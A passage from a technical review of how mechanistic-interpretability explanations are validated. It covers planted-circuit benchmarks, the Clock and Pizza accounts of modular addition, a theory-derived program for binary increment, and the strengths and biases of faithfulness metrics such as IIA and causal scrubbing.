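Gupta and colleagues also used the main networks to compare five methods that search for circuits, scoring each by how well it separated true connections from the rest. ACDC beat node subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components it can remove. The p-value was about 0.0004 and the effect size was 0.742, meaning a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on hand-found circuits and a few Tracr networks had not shown which of the two was better.

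ACDC mostly scored at least as well on the compiled networks as on the planted ones. This suggests that planted circuits are harder to find and that the networks containing them are not just compiled models with disguised weights.

However, part of ACDC's lead may come from the very small gradients in the planted networks, since subnetwork probing relies on gradients and ACDC doesn't. Gradients measure how much the output or error responds to tiny changes, and training each network to perfect scores may have made them this small. Small gradients can't be a problem for every gradient-based method, because the results of attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several points, were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

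### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network runs only one algorithm, whereas components in language models often serve several unrelated purposes. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks*, tried to reproduce this by training several circuits that share MLPs into one network. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things.

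They wrote programs by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing any token that has appeared before. They first planted each program in its own transformer to confirm that training could produce it, then combined programs into a larger one and planted that. Each input starts with a token that identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits use separate heads but share the same MLPs.

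When a swap between tasks takes the task token from one input and the rest from another, a bracket-checking circuit might receive the letter "c". Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones that the task allows. Almost all random bracket strings are unbalanced, so a network can reach about 99% accuracy on them by always answering "unbalanced", and most swaps would leave the right answer unchanged. They therefore included many strings in the training data that fail just one of the two conditions for balance, so that more swaps would change the right answer.

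Their most useful contribution may be a change to Strict IIT. The original strictness loss swaps one outside component at a time. Two outside heads could both duplicate the circuit's work, with a later MLP discarding the output of whichever head differs, and no single swap would reveal this. The revised version selects each outside component with 50% probability at every step and swaps all the selected ones together. Swapping every outside component every time would not be enough, because errors can cancel. In the 3x + 2 example, swapping x + 1 and 1 − x together leaves the answer at 5.

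Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 networks they later added to InterpBench. Their ablation results cover only the main networks, which they trained in the original way, so it is unclear whether the change reduces the damage from joint ablation.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also reviewed the InterpBench tasks that were public at the time and concluded that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. The five they considered most robust were the running fraction, the bracket difference, classifying tokens by frequency, removing consecutive duplicates and extracting unique tokens. In all five of these networks, components outside the planted circuit matter under zero ablation, compared with 3 of the other 11. The sample is small, but it suggests that planting a circuit appears to work best on the tasks that are least useful for testing explanations.

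Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check whether their combined networks had polysemantic neurons. They had planned to train sparse autoencoders on the networks and see whether the resulting features matched the planted tasks. They note that a mismatch would be ambiguous, because either the autoencoder or the planting could have caused it.

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to build known components into the architecture. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP's output is by construction a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The paper compares a transcoder, which learns the MLP's mapping from input to output, with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct only the output. The transcoder's vectors were 52.6% closer to the true ones, measured by cosine similarity. The components in this design are known, but nobody chose the algorithm they carry out.

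Others have designed networks that hold many small circuits in superposition. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a mathematical construction for such networks, correcting an earlier version in which errors grew too much from layer to layer. *Block structured computation in superposition* develops a special case of this construction. These constructions could produce networks whose intended mechanism is known with certainty, as with a compiler, and whose circuits overlap, unlike those in Tracr's networks, but only if interference between the circuits stays small. The calculations in *Rotations in Superposition* depend on no two circuits sharing more than one neuron, which allows much less overlap than the shared MLPs of Anders and Garriga-Alonso.

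## Using trained networks that have been reverse-engineered

Of the three kinds of network, those trained in the ordinary way and then reverse-engineered by hand have the least certain mechanisms. The most studied examples are networks trained on modular addition, and researchers have revised their analysis of these several times since 2023.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition keeps the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

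The algorithm uses a few frequencies. A frequency k places the numbers around a circle in steps of w = 2πk/P, so the number a sits at angle wa. For each frequency, the network does the following:

1. It embeds the inputs a and b as cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the angle-addition identities.
3. It scores every candidate answer c by how close its angle is to the summed angle.

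```
cos(w(a+b))   = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b))   = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
```

The last line is the score, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The network adds up the scores for each c across all its frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where 2 sits. The scores are:

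| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but with P = 113 and frequency 1, the next-best answer would score 0.998. Adding frequencies helps because they all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

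### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues looked for angles in the weights using the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had substantial weight in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The matrix that turns MLP activations into output scores was almost entirely made of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these key frequencies, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, the MLP's activations were about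 44.6·cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)sin(wb), which is very close to a multiple of the first identity. For each of the ten directions, the matching identity explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

They then intervened. Removing any one key frequency from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss, and removing those directions raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (about 4.73). The strictest ablation, which kept only the part of each neuron's activation that depends on a + b at a key frequency, cut the loss by 77%.

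Nanda and colleagues claimed on this basis to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai's team accepted their account and extended it to other group operations.

The evidence is strong for the embedding and the final scoring, but weaker for the step in between. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron with a formula containing products of at most two waves of one frequency, and for 433 of the 512 neurons the fit explained over 85% of the variance. This suggests that products appear somewhere in the attention or MLP layer, but it doesn't show how the network forms them. The ablations that reduced the loss are also a slight problem for the explanation, because a replacement that works better than the original describes a cleaner network than the one training produced.

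### A second algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a problem with the middle step of this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had standard attention, like Nanda's network. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every position always received the same amount, which meant attention could only add the two embeddings together. Both networks solved the task.

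Zhong and colleagues named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and attributed it to the network with standard attention. They argued that the constant-attention network runs a different algorithm, the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points on the circle. In the example modulo 5, the numbers 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°. Their midpoint lies inside the circle at 252°. Doubling that angle gives 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, which is again the position of 2. The doubling relies on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. An MLP can easily compute the absolute values in this formula, so the Pizza doesn't have to multiply one input by the other.

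However, the midpoint moves closer to the centre as the two inputs move further apart on the circle, and this weakens the score:

```
Clock score for c:  cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza score for c:  |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

The pairs (1, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 2) all sum to 2 modulo 5. At frequency 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for each pair, whereas the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31 respectively. Two inputs on opposite sides of the circle would have their midpoint at the centre and get no usable score, so a Pizza network needs other frequencies to cover such pairs.

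Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into tests:

| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance (low if the correct answer's score depends on a − b) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry (high if small changes to either input's embedding have the same effect) | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles of the embedding kept | 91.4% | 100% |

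They also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the network's output scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

That 75% is worth pausing on, because many researchers would accept an explanation that accounts for three quarters of the variance. The two formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative. Averaging over all inputs, one can calculate that the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in an ideal Pizza network. Nanda's strictest ablation should not separate the two algorithms either. Applied to an ideal Pizza network, it would remove the factor that depends on a − b, leave the Clock's scores, and make the network better. (The Clock formula with five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in Nanda's own output scores, which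 is more than an ideal Pizza network would allow.)

Many networks fitted neither the Pizza nor the Clock description. Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention and found that networks moved from Pizza-like to Clock-like, possibly with hybrids in between. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the other networks for future study. The mechanisms for modular addition are therefore "known" only in networks that researchers selected because they looked familiar.

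### Attempts at a single account

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks have more in common than this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine the number modulo 91. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10 modulo 91. Similarly, a neuron with one frequency is active only when the answer belongs to a certain set of candidates, and neurons with other frequencies narrow the set down.

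In the networks, the frequencies need not divide P, so the sets are only approximate. McCracken and colleagues prove that if frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to log P is enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones with high probability. They found that the number of frequencies grows at roughly this rate in transformers with either kind of attention and in plain MLPs. On their account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out the same abstract algorithm.

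Seven months later, an overlapping team downloaded Zhong's trained networks and examined what goes into the MLP neurons of each frequency (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In the supposed Clock network, as in the Pizza network, over 99% of the variance lay in two dimensions, and the points formed the disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. The team then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. The distributions for the two kinds of attention were nearly the same, about 0.02 apart, while each was about 0.1 from the distribution for an MLP that adds the embeddings. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

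If they are right, the explanation that Nanda and colleagues presented as complete is wrong about its central step. But I would not treat the new account as final.

Its proof that the Clock cannot occur assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which nearly rules out a product of the two. The evidence for this assumption is how well such sums fit real neurons, so the argument again depends heavily on variance explained, although 99% is far more convincing than 75%. Any single account must also accommodate the measurable differences between Zhong's two networks in gradient symmetry and distance irrelevance.

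*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also claims a complete explanation, an "end-to-end reverse engineering" of two-layer networks that covers both the final algorithm and how training reaches it.

### Which comparisons are circular

Researchers use some criterion to decide that a network has been fully reverse-engineered. Suppose someone tests ablation as a criterion by ablating everything in Nanda's network that the accepted explanation leaves out. The explanation will score well, but Nanda and colleagues accepted it partly because it passed that same ablation, so the score wouldn't show that ablation is a good criterion.

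*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that a good interpretation should satisfy. It treats the interpretation of a modular-arithmetic network as "already known". It also analyses a network that decides whether a type of logical formula can be true, and uses the axioms to guide the search for that network's interpretation. If the axioms accept both interpretations, this shows that they can be satisfied, but is little evidence that they would reject a false one.

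A low score for the accepted explanation is also hard to interpret, because that explanation may be wrong. If a criterion had rejected the Clock for a network with standard attention in early 2023, it would have seemed faulty, but now it might seem right. Researchers still disagree about whether the Clock or the Pizza is the true explanation of such a network, so ranking the two can't yet test a criterion.

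Some comparisons avoid the problem by using an explanation that is false whatever the network's full mechanism turns out to be. The design of Zhong's constant-attention network prevents attention from multiplying the inputs, so any explanation in which attention does this is false. A criterion that accepts such an explanation has failed, whether or not the Pizza account is correct. Explanations that predict the wrong answers are also certain to be false, but they are a weak test because they are so easy to reject.

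It also helps to use a criterion that played no part in finding the explanation. Proof bounds are a good example for the largest-number networks and for the MLPs in modular-addition networks, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the explanation was found. A strong guarantee gives the explanation independent support, while a weak one could result from a flaw in either the explanation or the proof technique.

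Researchers can also check whether two criteria rank a set of explanations in the same order. This comparison isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on which explanation is true. For the same reason, researchers can't use it to decide which criterion to trust when the rankings differ.

### A specification taken from theory

Another way to reduce the circularity is to write the explanation before looking at the network. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, took their explanation from formal results about which programs transformers can express. Those results apply to an idealised transformer and don't predict what a network will learn in training.

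The task was to add 1 to a binary number. The theory supplies a program in B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. For each position, it computes three variables:

- the copied bit, which is the input bit at that position
- the carry, which is 1 if all lower bits are 1
- the output bit, which is 1 if exactly one of the copied bit and the carry is 1 (an operation called XOR)

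For 1011, the carries from left to right are 0, 1, 1, 1, so the last three bits flip and the output is 1100.

Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with about 404,000 parameters on numbers of 8 to 24 bits, with five random seeds for each length. Every transformer reached perfect accuracy on the test inputs after a period of memorisation.

The program doesn't specify which activations hold each variable. Lu and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations along which swaps have the effect that the program predicts. They fitted each direction on 2,000 pairs of inputs and measured IIA on 1,000 others, where chance is 0.5. For 16-bit numbers, the results were:

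| Where they swapped | Copied bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After attention, layer 1 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After MLP, layer 1 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| After attention, layer 2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After MLP, layer 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The best score for each variable was at least 0.95 at every length. If the network follows the program, attention should retrieve the copied bit and MLPs should compute the other two variables, and the best locations fit this. Randomly chosen locations would fit one time in eight, so the match is modest evidence. The output bit's score is the least informative, because the network's answer comes almost directly from the last MLP layer, and any accurate network must represent the answer there.

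The study included a comparison with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a variable from the activations. Probes recovered all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. These directions would have passed a criterion based on reading out information, even though the network's later computation does not fully depend on them.

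Lu and colleagues also ran controls with false explanations. On an untrained network, the correct program scored about 0.5 for every variable. On a network trained to subtract 1, the addition program still scored 0.97 for the copied bit, which both tasks need, but only 0.54 for the carry and 0.52 for the output bit. During training on 16-bit numbers, the lowest of the three scores stayed below about 0.56 while the network was memorising, then passed 0.95 as it began to generalise. Some of the low early scores may reflect wrong answers on inputs the network had not memorised.

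In one control, Lu and colleagues replaced XOR with AND in the program. The output bit's score dropped to 0.52, but the scores for the copied bit and the carry stayed at 0.98 and 0.96. They take this as a sign that the method verifies each variable independently, but they define IIA by comparing the network's answer with the program's final answer, which depends on the output rule. If the carry is 0 and a swap changes the copied bit from 0 to 1, the XOR program outputs 1 and the AND program outputs 0. The copied bit's score should therefore have changed too, unless Lu and colleagues scored it in some other way.

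Long carries are also hard to test because they are rare. Only two of the 65,536 16-bit numbers produce a carry into the top bit, so any test of that carry must reuse the same two inputs. For 24 bits, Lu and colleagues drew 50,000 numbers from almost 17 million, and a random sample of that size would very probably contain none that produce a carry into the top bit.

The program came from theory and was not fitted to the network, which removes one source of circularity. But the claim that the network runs the program still rests mainly on IIA, so the study applies that criterion more than it tests it. A harder test would use a different algorithm that also gives the right answers. For example, the algorithm could find the last 0 in the number and flip every bit from there to the end, which turns 1011 into 1100 without computing a separate conjunction of lower bits for each position. A position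 is at or after the last 0 exactly when its carry is 1, so swapping the value that marks those positions would probably give the carry program a high score on a network that ran this other algorithm.

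## Scoring an explanation by intervening on the network

IIA, the score Lu and colleagues relied on, is one of several causal criteria. All test an explanation by changing activations and checking the output, but they differ in what the researcher replaces and so in what a perfect score shows. The compiled `frac_prevs` network, in which one MLP marks the x's (`is_x`) and one attention head averages the marks, is a convenient test case because its mechanism is known.

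### Circuit faithfulness

Circuit faithfulness measures how well a circuit works on its own, with everything outside it ablated. There are several ways to compare its output with the intact network's:

```
circuit error    = share of inputs x on which C(x) ≠ M(x)
faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|
recovered        = F(C) / F(M)
KL faithfulness  = − average over x of KL( M(x) ‖ C(x) )
```

M is the full network and C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated. F measures average performance, usually as the logit difference, which is the right answer's raw score minus a wrong answer's.

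For `frac_prevs`, the true circuit is the MLP and the head. A false explanation might leave out the MLP and claim that the head reads the letters directly from the embedding, which contains the same information. To test both explanations, we can run the network on "x a c x" and give the components outside each one's circuit the values they have on another prompt, called the donor.

| Circuit | Donor | Output | Positions that match |
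|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | none | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | |
| MLP and head (true) | "a x x c" | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 4 of 4 |
| Head only (false) | "a x x c" | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 | 2 of 4 |
| Head only (false) | "x c a x" | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | 4 of 4 |

The false circuit fails with the first donor because the head averages the donor's marks. It passes with the second donor, which has its x's in the same places, so replacing the MLP's output changes nothing.

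A perfect score shows that the circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour on these inputs with these replacement values, but not what its parts compute. The false knockout-tournament account of the largest-number network could therefore score as well as the true one if both accounts have the same attention head as their circuit.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out parts that the network uses. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, illustrates this with a network that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Either circuit is perfectly faithful alone, but an explanation that names only one is missing half the mechanism. The study therefore added two criteria:

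```
completeness:  |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C
minimality:    for every component v in C, there is a K for which
               |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large
```

To test completeness, the researcher ablates the same components K in the circuit and in the full network, then compares their performance. In the parallel example, suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0. If we ablate all of the first circuit, an explanation that names only that circuit scores 0, while the full network still scores 1 because the second circuit is intact. The difference of 1 shows that the explanation is missing part of the mechanism.

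Minimality tests whether each component in the explanation contributes something. Other components may be ablated first, because a backup can hide a component's contribution. If the explanation includes both parallel circuits, ablating part of the first has no effect until the second is ablated too.

A perfect completeness score would mean that the circuit and the network respond the same way to every such ablation, and a perfect minimality score would mean that the circuit has no unnecessary components. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so researchers can test only some of them in practice.

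The full GPT-2 model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, recovering 87%. Tests on randomly chosen subsets and on whole classes of heads suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which added components to K one at a time to maximize the mismatch, found subsets with a mismatch of up to 3.09.

The study also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. This circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, but the random and class-based tests more easily showed that it was incomplete.

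### Interchange intervention accuracy

Faithfulness tests usually check that the output stays the same. IIA also tests whether it changes in the way the explanation predicts. With base b, source s, program P, network N and mapping Π as in interchange intervention training, Geiger and colleagues define the score for a variable V as:

```
IIA(V) = average over all b, s of
         [ IntInv(P, b, s, V) = κ( IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) ) ]
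```

The bracket is 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. The function κ converts the network's output to the same form as the program's, for instance by picking the highest-scoring token.

In a test of the variable `is_x` in `frac_prevs`, the base input is "x a c x" and the source is "a x x c". With the source's values for `is_x`, the program outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Swapping in the MLP's output from the source gives the same result in the network, so the true mapping passes. A false mapping might place `is_x` in the embedding's dimension for "x". That mapping fails because the head doesn't read this dimension, so swapping it after the MLP has run leaves the output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

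If every source had its x's in the same places as its base, the false mapping would score 100%. If each token were "x" half the time at random, the mapping would match on all four positions in 1 of 16 pairs, an IIA of about 6%. A researcher who counted each position separately would report about 37% for the same mapping, so an IIA should be reported with a chance level and with whether it counts all four positions together or each one separately.

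The mapping can also lower the score of a true explanation. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-unit network that computes "and" correctly but rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees before storing them. If each input variable maps to one unit, 2 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong answer, for an IIA of about 94%. If the researcher first rotates the activations back, every swap gives the right answer, even though the network and the program are the same.

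A perfect IIA supports predictions about the effect of swapping the mapped activations, but it doesn't show that the network has computed the variable by that point. The same paper reports an IIA of 100% for a variable that represents whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". However, the activations contained separate representations of the two words, not one of the relation between them. The score was still perfect because swapping both words also swaps the relation.

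*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA as its "faithfulness metric", so a reported faithfulness score may not involve ablating the rest of the network.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a procedure that tests a whole explanation at once by making every replacement the explanation permits. The researcher supplies a dataset, a simplified graph of the claimed computation, and a mapping from that graph to the network. The procedure is:

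1. Pick an input and start at the network's output.
2. For each part that represents a variable, draw another input on which that variable has the same value, and use it to compute that part.
3. For parts that supposedly don't matter, use activations from a random input.
4. Work backwards in this way to the network's inputs, drawing new examples for each path.
5. Repeat for many inputs and compare the average loss with the original network's.

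```
recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)
```

L_shuffled is the loss when the correct labels are randomly reassigned. A network that performs as well as before the intervention scores 100%, and one that does no better than with shuffled labels scores 0%.

The output of `frac_prevs` stays correct when the mark at each position is taken from a different prompt that has the same mark there. Suppose someone claims instead that the MLP marks tokens equal to the *first* token. The first token always equals itself, so under this explanation its mark can come from any prompt, including "a x x c", where the MLP outputs 0 for the first token. Using that mark would change the first output for "x a c x" from 1 to 0. But if every prompt in the dataset begins with "x", the two descriptions always agree, and the false one passes the test.

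Redwood Research acknowledges this limitation, and that causal scrubbing can accept explanations that omit something important. For example, a network may have a useful shortcut and components that suppress it when it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the shortcut always applies, the suppressing components only do harm. Ignoring them can improve performance enough to offset the loss from omitting components that help, so an incomplete explanation can look complete. A perfect score therefore shows that the permitted replacements preserve average performance on this dataset, but a more specific explanation could still fail.

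Ranking explanations by this score alone would favour vague ones, because the lower scores came from explanations that ruled out more. For a small network that checks whether brackets balance, an explanation with claims about which three heads pass information to the output and about the inputs to two of them recovered 88% of the performance. Adding a claim about the third head's input reduced this to 72%. On a two-layer language model, a simple account of how heads continue repeated sequences recovered 35%, and a more elaborate one recovered 86%.

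Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented that the method had seen little use partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he believes they are. Another commenter applied it to the modular-addition explanation and found that the explanation held up quite well. Researchers now dispute the central step of that explanation, so the check may have been too coarse to test that step, or the step may be right after all.

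### Choices that change the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then rescored existing circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, with different ablation methods.

**Replacement values.** Mean ablation keeps the constants that zero ablation removes, but the average may be a combination of activations that never occurs. Resample ablation uses a real activation from another prompt. Redwood Research prefers it because the usual claim is that a component carries no *relevant information*, not that nothing uses its output. On the indirect-object circuit, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole components.

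**Nodes or edges.** Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores. The edge-based version with specified token positions best matched the original claim about the circuit. Its median score was well above 100%, so the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did.

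**Source of the replacements.** For the indirect-object task, the replacement prompts contain three different names, so they don't indicate which name is right. Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they averaged over more of these prompts. It was also higher for test sentences in which the repeated name came first.

Experimenters also choose whether to run the original prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or to run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's activations. In the second case, information from the restored activations can still travel through connections outside the circuit.

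The percentage recovered depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 73% recovered. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 50% and 1,000%, gives 525%. On the indirect-object circuit, averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

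Averaging the score instead of its error can also hide a circuit's mistakes. A circuit that recovers 50% of the model's logit difference on one prompt and 150% on another has a perfect average if the model's logit difference is the same on both, though it is off by 50 points each time. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the indirect-object scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit fits the model better on average than on many individual sentences.

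### How reliable the numbers are

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tries to separate real differences between circuits from noise by treating a discovered circuit as an estimate from a finite sample. It distinguishes variance, which is how much the circuit changes when the researcher draws new data, from sensitivity to the method. It measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 would score 50/150, or one third.

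Scores can be noisy even when the circuit is fixed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates a noise floor, which is how much two faithfulness estimates for the same circuit can differ because of sampling alone. A difference between two circuits' scores that is smaller than the floor is weak evidence that one circuit is better.

On one task, the floor was about 122 percentage points. The paper normalises faithfulness so that an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, but on this task the two performed almost equally well, so the calculation divided by a difference close to zero. *CircuitKIT* handles a similar problem by marking some normalised scores invalid when the original circuit's faithfulness is zero or negative.

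A low score on one prompt may not mean that the circuit is missing important edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested whether scores vary because a circuit found by averaging over many prompts suits some better than others. It found a separate circuit of the same size for each prompt, and the scores still varied widely. The paper attributes most poor scores to the way the metric interacts with the distribution of edge scores, not to missing important edges. Faithfulness also fluctuated as circuits grew, although ideally each added edge would improve it.

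*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* formally tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal, meaning it has no idle parts. It applies these tests to six circuits, some of them synthetic. A published circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. But when Geng and colleagues separately evaluated the published circuit for this task using resample ablation, it gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, so a minimal circuit may still be far from sufficient.

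*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all of its random sets. This shows that size alone doesn't explain the circuits' scores, but a circuit with half of the right edges would probably pass too. A harder test would compare each circuit with sets of the same size that differ from it by only a few edges.

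None of these statistical checks can detect bias in the criterion itself. Measuring on more prompts makes the score more precise, but an incorrect circuit can still score high.

### Scoring the true circuit

When the mechanism is known, researchers can look for such bias by scoring the correct explanation. If a test penalizes an explanation that includes everything the network uses, the test is at fault.

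Miller and colleagues did this with two compiled Tracr networks, including the running-fraction network. The attention head needs each token's position, which it gets directly from the embedding. Positions are the same in every prompt of a given length, so resampling that connection has no effect, and the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing it removes the positions, so the head can no longer distinguish earlier tokens from later ones. If it then spread its attention evenly over "x a c x", it would output 1/2 everywhere, which is wrong at the first and third positions.

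An earlier comparison of three search methods treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the true circuit, but searched using resampling or approximations to it. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to score individual connections and compared the results with the connections needed under resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

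They conclude that the best circuit is undefined until someone specifies the ablation. That seems right about circuits, but the mechanism was never in doubt, since the program uses positions. One circuit contains the connections the computation needs, and the other contains those that carry information that varies between prompts. If a circuit is supposed to contain everything the network needs, one without the position connection should fail the zero-ablation test.

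The equal-sized rival circuits that Geng and colleagues built provide broader evidence. On ten InterpBench networks, they paired each planted circuit with altered ones and counted how often KL faithfulness preferred the circuit that agreed less with the full model:

| Replacement values | Pairs ranked wrongly, range across networks | Largest average loss in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 0% to 9.3% | 0.3 points |
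| Mean | 0% to 15.6% | 2.3 points |
| Zero | 0% to 77.2% | 61.3 points |

In these comparisons, resampling made mistakes only between circuits that were nearly tied. Zero ablation sometimes ranked a far worse circuit higher, which fits the earlier finding that constants from outside the planted circuits matter. However, the setup favors resampling, because Geng and colleagues also measured agreement by resampling and Strict IIT trains networks to pass swap tests.

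Resampling did less well at choosing between two altered circuits. It ranked up to 16.3% of these pairs wrongly, and across the ten networks, 1,138 of its 4,787 mistakes lowered agreement by at least 5 percentage points. Changing the output measure didn't solve the problem. Across these networks and four tasks in pretrained models, resampling ranked 3.7% of such pairs wrongly with KL divergence, 6.1% with logit difference and 5.2% with probability difference.

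Geng and colleagues attribute these mistakes to context distortion, meaning that ablation gives the components inside a circuit inputs they wouldn't normally receive. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits, mostly ones that search methods had found, and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking both on the prompts used to choose that restoration and on new prompts.

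This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some successes may be due to chance. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and see how often it reverses the ranking.

The planted circuits also indicate what score to expect from a true explanation. Under resampling, they agreed with their networks on 97.3% to 100% of answers, so a researcher who accepted only perfect agreement would have rejected some of them. Part of the shortfall may come from imperfect planting. A perfect score would not identify the true explanation either, since Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible explanations of the same network can all reach it.

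## How many explanations pass the intervention tests

Méloux and colleagues found their competing explanations by using networks small enough to check every candidate of the kinds they considered. Each network had two inputs and two hidden layers and learned a logic gate such as XOR, so the researchers knew which function it computed. But they trained the networks normally and didn't plant an algorithm, so they couldn't tell which candidate, if any, was the true mechanism.

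### Three counts from one network

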